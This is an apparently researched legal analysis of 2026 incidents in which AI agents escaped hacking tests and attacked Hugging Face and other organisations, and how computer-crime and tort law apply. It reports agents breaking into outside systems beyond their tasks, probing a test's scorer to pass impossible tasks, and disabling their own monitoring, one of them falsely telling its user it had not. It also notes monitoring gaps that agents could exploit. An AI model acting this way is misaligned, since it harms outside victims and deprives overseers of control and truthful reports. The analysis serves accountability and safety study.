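Employees had seen signs of trouble for weeks. In May, agents in training began leaving messages for one another on an internal service meant only to supply them with software, and by May 26 some had reached the internet. An internal team noticed examples of both around then. On June 27 a security alert led responders to agents in a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On July 5 responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline and added protections, and the hacking tests resumed on July 7. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were not then aware of the message board or its significance.

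Agents reached the internet again on July 8. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, communicated on an unsanctioned message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's own analysis found more than 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13, according to Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026). OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems, which run its live service, to July 11–13.

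METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than at stealing the answers. Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test, and they looked for a general way to get a passing score anyway. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks. None of this suggests that an employee wanted a break-in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

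The harm was real but limited. The agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and gained full control of at least one machine. They obtained passwords and some internal data, downloaded four private code repositories, and passed some users' private data through public parts of the site. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI's agents also hacked four other services, which Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) does not name.

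Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI knew of it. It disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, and said it had reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On July 19 an alert about a separate attack inside OpenAI's network led staff back to the hacking tests. The following day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and the two companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI announced its role on July 21, eight days after the attack ended. Hugging Face's records already contained the address of an OpenAI server, so it might eventually have traced the attack without help, though a victim with weaker security staff might never have done so.

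The evidence of what the agents did is stronger than that of what employees knew. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, so many that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. Their assignment did not include the earlier training incidents or OpenAI's own investigation. The account of the warnings in May, June and early July therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI, and an argument that the company was careless would depend heavily on those warnings.

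### Similar break-ins

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic began the review on July 23, stopped all its hacking tests that day, and notified the organisations on July 27. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything, so they could not have sued or called the police before Anthropic told them.

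The facts differ from scenario 1 in a legally relevant way. Anthropic had told the models to break into a target and said they were in a simulation without internet access. The internet connection was in fact open because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside firm that supplied the test environment. The agents therefore did not have to break out of anything, and the two companies shared responsibility for the mistake.

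In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of an organisation's live data. It recognised that the system was real and carried on. In a different incident, a newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning that the models mostly did what people had asked. That fairly describes the open connection, but it fits the Opus 4.7 incident less well.

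An outside body sometimes runs the test instead of the developer. OpenAI describes a hacking test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately allowed internet access but authorised attacks only on a simulated network. GPT-5.6 Sol still took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into that network. The institute had not told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet, and it considers this a possible cause.

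Some incidents have also affected government bodies. On June 18 an OpenAI agent looking for information about public spending on medicines entered an Australian health-services portal without authorisation and opened some private files, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. OpenAI identified the incident on August 11 and informed the Australian government on September 10. Officials said the agent had not accessed anyone's personal data. The Insider, a Russian news site, reports that agents collecting data from US federal websites also went beyond their tasks.

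The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. Many of these cases were probably much less serious than the Hugging Face attack, since the company's examples include agents that got around subscription barriers. But the number of cases makes it hard to treat scenario 1 as a freak accident.

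### Monitoring failures and the September pause

The July 19 alert concerned OpenAI agents that had gained control of the company's own research computers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI says that this activity did not contribute to the Hugging Face attack and that the incident did not affect its customers' data. The intrusion was serious, but its only known victim was OpenAI.

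Two incidents in October are closer to scenario 2. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes both, based on a report that OpenAI updated on October 20. On October 3, an agent turned off alerts to the security team because it applied an earlier instruction not to send messages too broadly. On October 6, another agent removed a program's connection to the monitoring system while copying the program's functions from existing code, then falsely told the user that it had not. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026) reports that a different agent had warned this second agent not to disable the monitoring, even temporarily.

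OpenAI detected both incidents on the day they happened, but neither reached the severity level at which its systems automatically stop the work. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company had also seen several other cases in which agents started software with the monitoring off. The company said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation, and it was still investigating whether the agents had followed instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring. There is no sign that any employee asked for the monitoring to be turned off. Ghaffary's *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (2026) notes that the report listed no affected outsiders.

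METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found previously undetected flaws in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in 2026. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified this. A law that requires a company to report incidents might not require it to report such a flaw, because a weakness is not in itself an incident.

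OpenAI paused training after a research model in a training environment gained limited internet access on September 20 and contacted a public chatbot. The model's task was to identify the author of a blog post. According to Mediafax, the monitoring system flagged the event after about 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. A later analysis found other cases, some of which the monitoring system had rated as less serious than OpenAI expected. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports that a kill switch failed.

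OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and running them internally until October 1. It had already paused some training for two weeks after the July attack. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades made after that attack were insufficient. During the second pause, OpenAI used teams of agents to attack its own defences. The agents found more routes to the internet, which the company closed before resuming.

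The company decided on both pauses itself. They show that a frontier developer can stop this work for days or weeks when it wants to, which is relevant to whether an authority could order the same thing. The two and a half hours are less encouraging, because OpenAI controlled the machines and already had a reviewer looking at the problem, whereas a court or agency would first have to hear about it.

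### What is hypothetical in scenarios 3 to 5

Much of scenario 3 is already happening at Anthropic, though human researchers there remain in control. In the scenario, agents do most of the research and the company keeps quiet about it, whereas Anthropic has published figures on its progress and let METR examine its work.

People inside the industry think automated AI research is close. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi describes a paper whose contributors include senior people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The paper warns that automated AI research may be imminent and could lead to a loss of control, and it calls on the government to quickly gain insight into the situation. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has written that the rise of machine intelligence, including possible recursive self-improvement, calls for "extreme caution", a remark OpenAI repeats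 in its policy proposals. These are forecasts by well-informed people. The scenario tests how the law would apply while the research is going on and nobody yet knows whether it is dangerous, so it does not depend on the forecasts being right about the danger.

Scenario 4 combines a realistic discovery with an invented concealment. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models were reaching the highest level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines that level as one that could introduce unprecedented routes to severe harm. Soon after the September pause, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because internal tests had found more deception than in its predecessor and a tendency to act without permission. OpenAI told the public in both cases,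 and the scenario is about what would have happened legally if it had not.

A company may also be wrong about its model without concealing anything. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused access to a model built for long tasks after limited internal use revealed new kinds of failure that its tests had missed. Before that, OpenAI could in good faith have described its test results as reassuring. Scenario 4 therefore includes a written report to the chief executive, which removes any doubt about what the company knew.

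Scenario 5 is hypothetical. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reports that in October federal agents arrested a Saudi engineer at OpenAI whom prosecutors accuse of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The charge concerns intercepted conversations, not model weights. The case is still a reason to vary who the thief is, because an employee may already have permission to use computers that an outsider would have to break into.

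### Facts to change

One important difference between the Hugging Face break-in and scenario 1 is that OpenAI's staff had seen agents get past their limits before. The following table lists this and other facts that could alter a legal answer if changed one at a time.

| Scenario | Fact to change | What it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Break-out | Staff had seen agents get past a test's limits weeks earlier | What the company knew, and whether it took reasonable care |
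| 1. Break-out | Staff left the usual safeguards on | Whether it took reasonable care |
| 1. Break-out | The agents enter a government computer | Which laws apply, and who enforces them |
| 2. Disabled monitoring | An employee told the agent to remove the monitoring | Whether anyone at the company acted intentionally |
| 2. Disabled monitoring | The company had publicly promised to monitor every agent | Whether it deceived anyone |
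| 2. Disabled monitoring | Customers' data leaks while the monitoring is off | Whether there is an outside victim |
| 3. Quiet self-improvement | The company's shares trade on a stock exchange | What it must tell investors |
| 3. Quiet self-improvement | Some of the researchers are foreign nationals | Whether export rules apply to work inside the company |
| 3. Quiet self-improvement | An employee warns an outside authority and loses her job | Whether the law protects her |
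| 4. Concealed capability | The company's shares trade on a stock exchange | Whether investors can act on its silence or its false statement |
| 4. Concealed capability | The company sells access to the model | Whether consumer and product laws apply |
| 5. Stolen model | A security review had identified the weakness six months earlier | Whether the company took reasonable care |
| 5. Stolen model | The thief is an employee | Whether the thief had permission to use the computers |
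| 5. Stolen model | Someone uses the copy to attack a hospital | Whether the company must pay for harm that a criminal caused |

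## Computer crime law and the problem of intent

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, section 1030 of the federal criminal code. It protects government computers, bank computers and computers connected to the internet against trespassing, threats, damage and espionage, according to *Cybercrime* (Doyle 2010), an overview written for Congress. The Act may be hard to apply to the break-out in scenario 1. *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, an analysis of the real incident by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, observes that the Act would probably prohibit what the agents did if a human had done it. But no individual directed the agents, and the Act punishes only people and organisations with a particular state of mind.

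### What the Act forbids

Four offences in Title 18 of the U.S. Code could plausibly apply to a break-out. One concerns obtaining information and three concern damage.

| Offence | What the defendant must do | Mental state for the damage | Usual maximum sentence, first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information, (a)(2) | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it | No damage needed | One year, or five in aggravated cases |
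| Intentional damage, (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly transmit a program, code or command | Intent | Ten years |
| Reckless damage, (a)(5)(B) | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation | Recklessness | Five years |
| Damage and loss, (a)(5)(C) | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation | None | One year |

The ten-year and five-year maximums for damage apply only if the offence causes one of several listed harms, such as losses of at least $5,000 in a year, a physical injury, or damage to ten or more computers. Obtaining information carries up to five years in prison if the information is worth more than $5,000, or if the defendant acted for commercial advantage or to further another crime or civil wrong. A company cannot go to prison, so it would pay a fine. It would also forfeit any personal property it used to commit the offence, which might conceivably include the computers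 that ran the agents.

The Act defines damage as impairment to the "integrity or availability" of data, a program, a system or information. Loss is broader and includes the reasonable cost of responding to an offence, assessing the damage and restoring the system.

Subsection (g) lets a victim of damage or loss sue the violator for compensation and ask a court to order the violator to stop. The victim must show that the conduct involved one of five listed harms, and most businesses would rely on a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. If that is the only listed harm, they can recover only economic damages. They must sue within two years of the act or of discovering the damage. Subsection (g) also rules out any claim for the negligent design or manufacture of software. A victim therefore cannot sue under the Act merely because a developer built an unsafe agent, and must prove that the developer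 committed one of the offences.

### The break-out, element by element

| Element | Scenario 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A person or organisation | The developer is a corporation | Satisfied |
| Access | Agents running on the company's computers entered the firm's servers | Probably satisfied, if a court treats the agents' entry as the company's |
| No authorisation | The firm gave no permission | Satisfied |
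| Intent to access | No employee ordered the intrusion or knew of it at the time | Very doubtful |
| Protected computer | A business's servers, connected to the internet | Satisfied |
| Information obtained | The agents copied private data | Satisfied |
| Damage | The firm paid for repairs | Depends on what it had to repair |
| Loss | $400,000 | Satisfied, at 80 times the threshold |

The damage element is uncertain. Copying a file leaves the original intact and available, and the definition of damage does not mention confidentiality. If the agents only copied data, and the firm spent its money on strengthening its defences, a prosecutor would probably have to rely on the offence of obtaining information. If the agents altered accounts or programs, the damage offences could apply.

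The realistic defendants are the company and its employees, and the case against them depends on intent. A lawyer might try to argue that an AI agent is also a "person", since the definition ends with "legal or other entity", but in August 2026 a federal appeals court described an AI shopping assistant as "a tool, not a person".

### The argument that recklessness is enough

Lawyers at Ballard Spahr made the fullest argument for liability soon after the Hugging Face attack. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) suggest that a prosecutor could charge OpenAI with the reckless damage offence, arguing that the company recklessly disregarded a known risk by running its test with safeguards off and a restricted link to outside networks. A victim could then sue on the same theory.

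They find support in *United States v. Morris*. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from one computer to another. It spread much faster than he had planned and crashed machines at universities and military sites. Morris had not meant to harm anyone, but in 1991 the federal appeals court that covers New York upheld his conviction. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI, since the Morris worm "was also an experiment that escaped the lab".

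Cohen and colleagues also cite *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which a car owner complained that a remote software update had damaged his vehicle's system. A federal court in Georgia found that he had adequately alleged intent, even though the damage was unintended.

Both cases show that a defendant can violate the Act without wanting to cause harm, but neither removes the requirement of intentional access. In the reckless damage offence, "recklessly" describes how the defendant causes the damage, not how they gain access. The offence therefore covers a person who deliberately enters a hospital's network out of curiosity and recklessly crashes it, but not a company that was reckless about whether a break-in would happen.

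This answers Schneier's question. Morris wrote his program to get into other people's computers, and the court held that the government had to prove that he intended the access, but not that he intended the damage. Porsche likewise meant to send the update to its customers' cars. In scenario 1, by contrast, staff wanted the agents to stay inside the test.

The computers in the test belonged to the company, which had agreed to the attack. This weakens a reply that a prosecutor could make, that the staff did want the agents to hack something and that Morris had not picked each of his targets either. Similarly, a person who fires at a paper target and hits a passer-by has not intended to shoot anyone, though they may have committed some other crime based on recklessness.

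Anthropic's incidents fit the statutory wording more closely, because its staff did instruct Claude to break into a target. But they believed the target was simulated, and an honest mistake of that kind usually means the defendant did not intend the unlawful access.

Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap in Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990, and asks whether a developer that carelessly or recklessly releases a dangerous AI system should be guilty of a crime. Section 1030 contains no such offence either. Congress chose to require intent rather than make reckless access a crime.

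### Wilful blindness and earlier warnings

Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts treat a person who deliberately avoids the truth as if they knew it. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The Court said that recklessness and negligence are not enough.

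Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), another law firm's advisory, suggests that the doctrine of wilful blindness could matter when a company deploys highly capable agents and deliberately avoids asking how they complete their tasks. Companies may well be tempted to do this, since nobody can read every step that thousands of agents take. The doctrine would not help much in scenario 1, because staff had never seen agents get past the limits of a test and nothing suggests that they avoided looking. A company that discovers an intrusion a week late may just have poor monitoring. Wilful blindness also substitutes for knowledge, and a court might not accept it in place of the intent that section 1030 requires.

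The case would be stronger if staff had seen agents escape a test a few weeks earlier, as some OpenAI employees had before the Hugging Face attack. Alston & Bird writes that ignored warnings, disabled safety controls and excessive permissions could all affect the analysis of intent, and that a prosecution may be difficult without them.

There were also public warnings. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they*, a blog post by seldo, points to a May 11, 2026 paper on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark whose sixteen authors included people from OpenAI. GPT-5.5 captured 210 of the benchmark's "flags", the hidden items that prove a successful attack, but 90 did not count because the model used a different vulnerability from the one assigned. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reports that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos escaped an isolated system after a researcher challenged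 it to.

This evidence would help to prove recklessness, but it is weaker proof that anyone intended to attack an outsider, because using the wrong flaw inside a benchmark is very different from breaking into another company. Criminal law sometimes treats people as intending a result that they know is practically certain, so a prosecutor would want an email showing that an engineer predicted such an attack and ran the test anyway. However, Reuters' sources said that OpenAI did not notice the attack until after someone had notified the FBI, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

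### How a company acquires intent

A corporation has no mind of its own, so courts attribute its employees' intent to it. The Supreme Court approved this for federal crimes in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), after the railway's employees paid illegal rebates to a sugar company. A company is guilty if an employee, even a junior one, commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. If one engineer had deliberately sent the agents into the New York firm to get a better test result, that engineer's intent could be enough to convict the developer.

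Large companies present a further problem because knowledge is scattered among their staff. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury combine what different employees knew about a customer's unreported cash withdrawals. By that reasoning, a developer might "know" that agents had reached the internet and that its safeguards were off, even if no single employee knew both facts. Courts have been much more reluctant to combine employees' knowledge to establish intent, and two employees who each know half of a danger have not thereby decided to break into anything.

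Prosecutors might try to use the agents' intent to prove the company's. METR found that agents attacking Hugging Face had recognised in their written reasoning that the attack went beyond their tasks. If a human employee had written that and continued, it would have been excellent evidence against the company. But the rule about employees depends on a human committing the offence. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026), a commentary in a Harvard law journal, explains that agency law regards computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. On Wu's reading, the intent that section 1030 requires must belong to a human.

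A court could extend the employee rule to AI agents. This would have some logic, since a company would otherwise reduce its exposure to criminal law by replacing staff with agents. But judges normally resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, a principle called the rule of lenity. An extension this large would more naturally come from Congress.

Prosecutors have struggled to convict technology makers even when they had to prove only recklessness. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide to criminal liability for generative AI, describes how Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people, and the jury acquitted the company. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the car company and charged the distracted backup driver instead. California prosecutors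 did win convictions against an owner of two dogs that killed a neighbour, but that owner had ignored repeated warnings and about 30 earlier incidents.

These cases suggest that a record of specific warnings matters a great deal, but they all involved a death, while the New York firm lost only money and the privacy of some data. If a break-out shut down a hospital and a patient died, state prosecutors could consider homicide charges that do not require intentional access to a computer.

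It is therefore arguable that section 1030 forbids the company's conduct in scenario 1, but only if a court accepts that intending a hacking test amounts to intending the real intrusion. Compensation under subsection (g) is arguable on the same condition, because the victim firm can sue only over a violation. Legal experts consulted for Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* thought that civil suits would most likely rest on negligence. The grade is none for both required precautions and informing an authority, because the Act contains no safety standard for tests and does not oblige the developer or the victim to report an intrusion. A judge could forbid a repetition, but nobody could have asked for an order in time to stop this intrusion, because it was over before the company discovered its role.

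### *Amazon v. Perplexity* and agents that work for users

The first federal appeals court decision to apply the Act to AI agents arose from a dispute about online shopping, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop for the user. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products had no permission to use the store, and sued in November 2025.

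On March 9, 2026, a district judge granted an injunction against Perplexity. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), she found that Amazon would probably win because Perplexity lacked Amazon's authorisation, regardless of what Amazon's customers had permitted. She relied on an earlier case in which a company that gathered data from Facebook needed permission from both Facebook and its users. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

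On August 4 the Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside. It reasoned that the Act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, that "whoever" means a person, and that the person who accessed Amazon was the customer using the assistant as a tool. The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. But they said they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and had not decided whether Perplexity could escape tort claims (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

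A software trade group complained that the decision left "profound uncertainty" about when an operator is responsible for its agent's actions, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court rejected Amazon's further challenge on September 10, so the August ruling stands.

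Perplexity's success against Amazon would give little help to an AI developer accused over scenario 1. Perplexity succeeded because its customer's own browser made the connection to Amazon. In an internal test there is no customer, and the agents contact the victim from the developer's machines. Ropes & Gray warns that courts may decide differently when an agent communicates directly with someone else's servers. Wu would consider whom the agent was acting for instead of the technical design, but that also points to the developer, which ordered the test for its own purposes.

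The ruling therefore makes it easier to argue that the developer "accessed" the firm's computers through its tool. It does not help prove intent, because the judges did not consider any element beyond access.

They reached the same result under California's computer crime law, which McCarthy describes as broader than the federal Act. The California law also covers a person who knowingly and without permission causes access to a computer. When a developer's agents escape, "causes" describes the developer's role better than "accesses" does, and wilful blindness can substitute for knowledge more easily than for intent. In scenario 1, however, no employee knew of the intrusion or deliberately avoided knowing, so the state law has much the same difficulty.

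### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, about five weeks before the Hugging Face attack. It directs agencies to protect federal systems against AI-enabled risks and to work with companies on security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Section 4, on crime, directs the Attorney General to "prioritize the enforcement" of section 1030 against anyone who uses AI to illegally access or damage a computer. The section also covers people who use agents to unlawfully obtain data that someone then uses for a criminal or unlawful purpose.

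Section 4 of the order relies on existing statutes and adds no offence, as the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) notes. A president can tell prosecutors which crimes to pursue first but cannot create a crime. Cohen and colleagues therefore overstate the order's effect when they write that, with it in place, companies testing AI agents may face criminal and civil exposure "that did not exist just a few months ago".

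The words "illegally" and "unlawfully" refer back to section 1030, under which the prosecutor still has to prove intentional access. The order does not change any grade, though it may make an investigation more likely, which matters to a company deciding how carefully to run its tests.

### When the computers belong to the company

Section 1030 protects computers against people who have no right to use them. In scenario 2, the agent removes monitoring software from the company's own systems. The company decides who may use those systems and so cannot trespass on them, and the agent is not a person the Act can punish. The false statement that the monitoring was still running does not change this. The same reasoning applies to the OpenAI agents that gained control of OpenAI's research computers in July 2026.

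This could change in two situations. First, an employee who told the agent to delete the monitoring without permission might be guilty of intentionally damaging the employer's system, though the company would be the victim and could decide not to complain. Second, if the company rented its computers from a cloud provider, agents that broke into parts of the provider's network reserved for other customers would raise the same questions as scenario 1.

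Scenario 3 is further from what the Act covers. For three months the agents do manager-approved work on machines they have permission to use, and no element of section 1030 concerns how capable a model becomes. The answer to all five questions is "none". The answers are the same for scenario 4, because knowing that a model could attack a water utility is not access to the utility's computers, and the Act does not deal with false statements about safety.

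In scenario 5 the Act applies to the thieves, as Congress intended. Outsiders used a contractor's password to enter the company's computers without permission and copied valuable information, so they clearly committed the offence of obtaining information. The company could also sue them for the cost of its response, if it ever learned who they were. But the Act doesn't require the developer to protect the weights or report the theft. Even if a security review had identified the weakness six months earlier, the developer would still be the victim under the Act. If someone later used the copied weights to attack a hospital, the attacker, not the developer, would have intentionally accessed the hospital's computers.

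The result is less clear if the thief is an employee. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant did not violate the Act by searching a licence-plate database in exchange for money, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was improper. An engineer with permission to open the weight files could make a similar defence, so prosecutors would probably turn to trade secret law.

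### Prosecutions since the 2026 incidents

No federal prosecution of OpenAI or Anthropic over these intrusions appears to be public as of early December 2026. Alston & Bird found no cases on criminal liability under the Act for autonomous hacking by AI agents as of July 30. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement. Investigators may still be working in secret, as they often do until they bring charges, or they may have decided that they could not prove intent.

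The visible response has come from a senator and two states. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry on September 10 and called decisions by OpenAI's leadership "reckless" (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Even if that description is fair, recklessness about a break-in does not meet section 1030's mental-state requirement. Alabama's attorney general has begun an investigation (Insurance Journal, *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*, 2026), and California has brought a civil suit. Federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, so they have until July 2031 for the Hugging Face attack.

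## Tort law: paying for harm, and preventing it

If the software firm in scenario 1 sues for negligence, it has to show that the developer was careless and that the carelessness caused a kind of loss that courts will compensate. It doesn't have to prove that anyone intended the break-in. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in a Yale law journal, Ramakrishnan describes ordinary negligence as the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. It is also the broadest kind. The duty to take reasonable care applies even if a company hasn't sold or released anything, so it covers careless testing of a model and careless storage of its weights.

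### Duty, breach and causation

The firm would have to prove four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage.

A company generally owes a duty of care to anyone whose person or property its activities foreseeably put at risk. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example close to scenario 1. Researchers ask a model to write a computer worm as a test, and the worm escapes through a flaw in the company's containment and damages property on millions of machines. The paper considers it plausible that the developer would be liable.

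To prove breach, the firm could point out that staff had turned off the model's safeguards, that a supposedly sealed environment had a way out, and that the company took a week to discover its role. The company could reply that it had to turn off the safeguards to measure the model's full ability, and that nobody there had ever seen agents get past the limits of a test. A jury could reasonably go either way. If staff had seen an escape a few weeks earlier, as some OpenAI employees had, the company's reply would be much weaker. Such warnings matter under section 1030 only if they show intent, but in a negligence case they are directly relevant to what a careful company would have done.

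The firm cannot see how the developer works internally, so it may struggle to say exactly what went wrong. Courts already let juries infer negligence from some accidents, such as a barrel of flour falling from a warehouse window onto a passer-by. Ramakrishnan proposes a similar rule for AI. If a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, a jury could find the developer negligent without further proof. Judges could adopt this rule without new legislation, but he presents it as a development of the law, not settled doctrine.

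To prove causation, the firm must connect its loss to the careless part of the company's conduct. That is easy if the mistake was leaving a route to the internet, because the agents could not have reached New York without it. It is harder if the mistake was testing the containment too little, since the company can say that more tests would also have missed the flaw. Ramakrishnan reports that Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, expects this requirement to defeat many claims against AI developers. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax it. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it.

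### When the only loss is money

Damage may be the hardest element for the firm to establish. Courts compensate people for careless injury to their bodies or property, but usually not for purely financial loss, partly because one accident can cause such losses for an almost unlimited number of people. The California Supreme Court applied this rule in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), after a gas leak drove thousands of residents from their homes near Los Angeles. Local businesses lost customers, but they could not recover the lost income by suing for negligence because the leak had not damaged their property. New York's courts take a similar approach.

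The software firm has a stronger claim than those businesses because the agents entered its machines. If they corrupted programs or deleted files, the firm can argue that its software is property and that it paid to repair the damage. If they only copied data, the argument is weaker. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee sent mass emails to Intel's staff against the company's wishes. Intel sued for trespass to chattels, or interference with someone's movable property. It lost in the California Supreme Court because the emails had not damaged its computers or impaired how they worked, and the time its staff spent on the emails did not count as harm to the computers. The developer would cite that decision to contest whatever part of the $400,000 the firm spent on investigation.

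The firm could therefore be unable to recover the cost of responding to an unintended intrusion. Section 1030 expressly counts that cost as a loss, but it requires intent. The firm could sue for negligence without proving intent, but a court may not count the cost as a loss.

California allows recovery of financial loss where the two sides have a special relationship. For example, a restaurant could sue a contractor whose slow building work kept customers away. But recovery depends heavily on whether the defendant's work was meant to affect the victim, and the developer never meant its test to affect the firm. Ramakrishnan calls cases like this a "remedial black hole". He would extend the duty of care to financial loss when an agent does something that would be a crime or intentional tort if a person did it. He writes mainly about agents that a company releases, but his reasoning applies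 equally to an escape from a test. For now, compensation in scenario 1 is arguable. It depends on whether a court treats the firm's loss as damage to property or extends the duty to financial loss. If the agents had instead shut down a hospital's equipment and injured a patient, the developer would clearly owe a duty, and the dispute would be about whether it breached that duty.

### How much care is reasonable

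Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known definition of reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. A defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden (B) is smaller than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L):

B < P × L

Suppose better containment would cost $20 million and remove a 1% chance of agents escaping and causing $5 billion of harm. The expected harm is 0.01 × $5 billion, or $50 million, so a company that refused to pay for the containment would be negligent. But only the harm that the precaution prevents counts. If the same $20 million reduced the chance from 1% to 0.7%, it would prevent $15 million of expected harm, and the company could reasonably decline.

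The loss in the formula is the loss a careful company would have foreseen, which may be much larger than the loss that occurred. The New York firm lost $400,000, but the agents might have entered a bank or a hospital, so the developer cannot defend itself by comparing the cost of containment with the firm's loss alone.

The probability is much harder to estimate, because nobody has good statistics on how often agents escape and the developer knows more than any outsider. Juries do not usually do this calculation anyway. Under California's standard instruction, jurors decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation.

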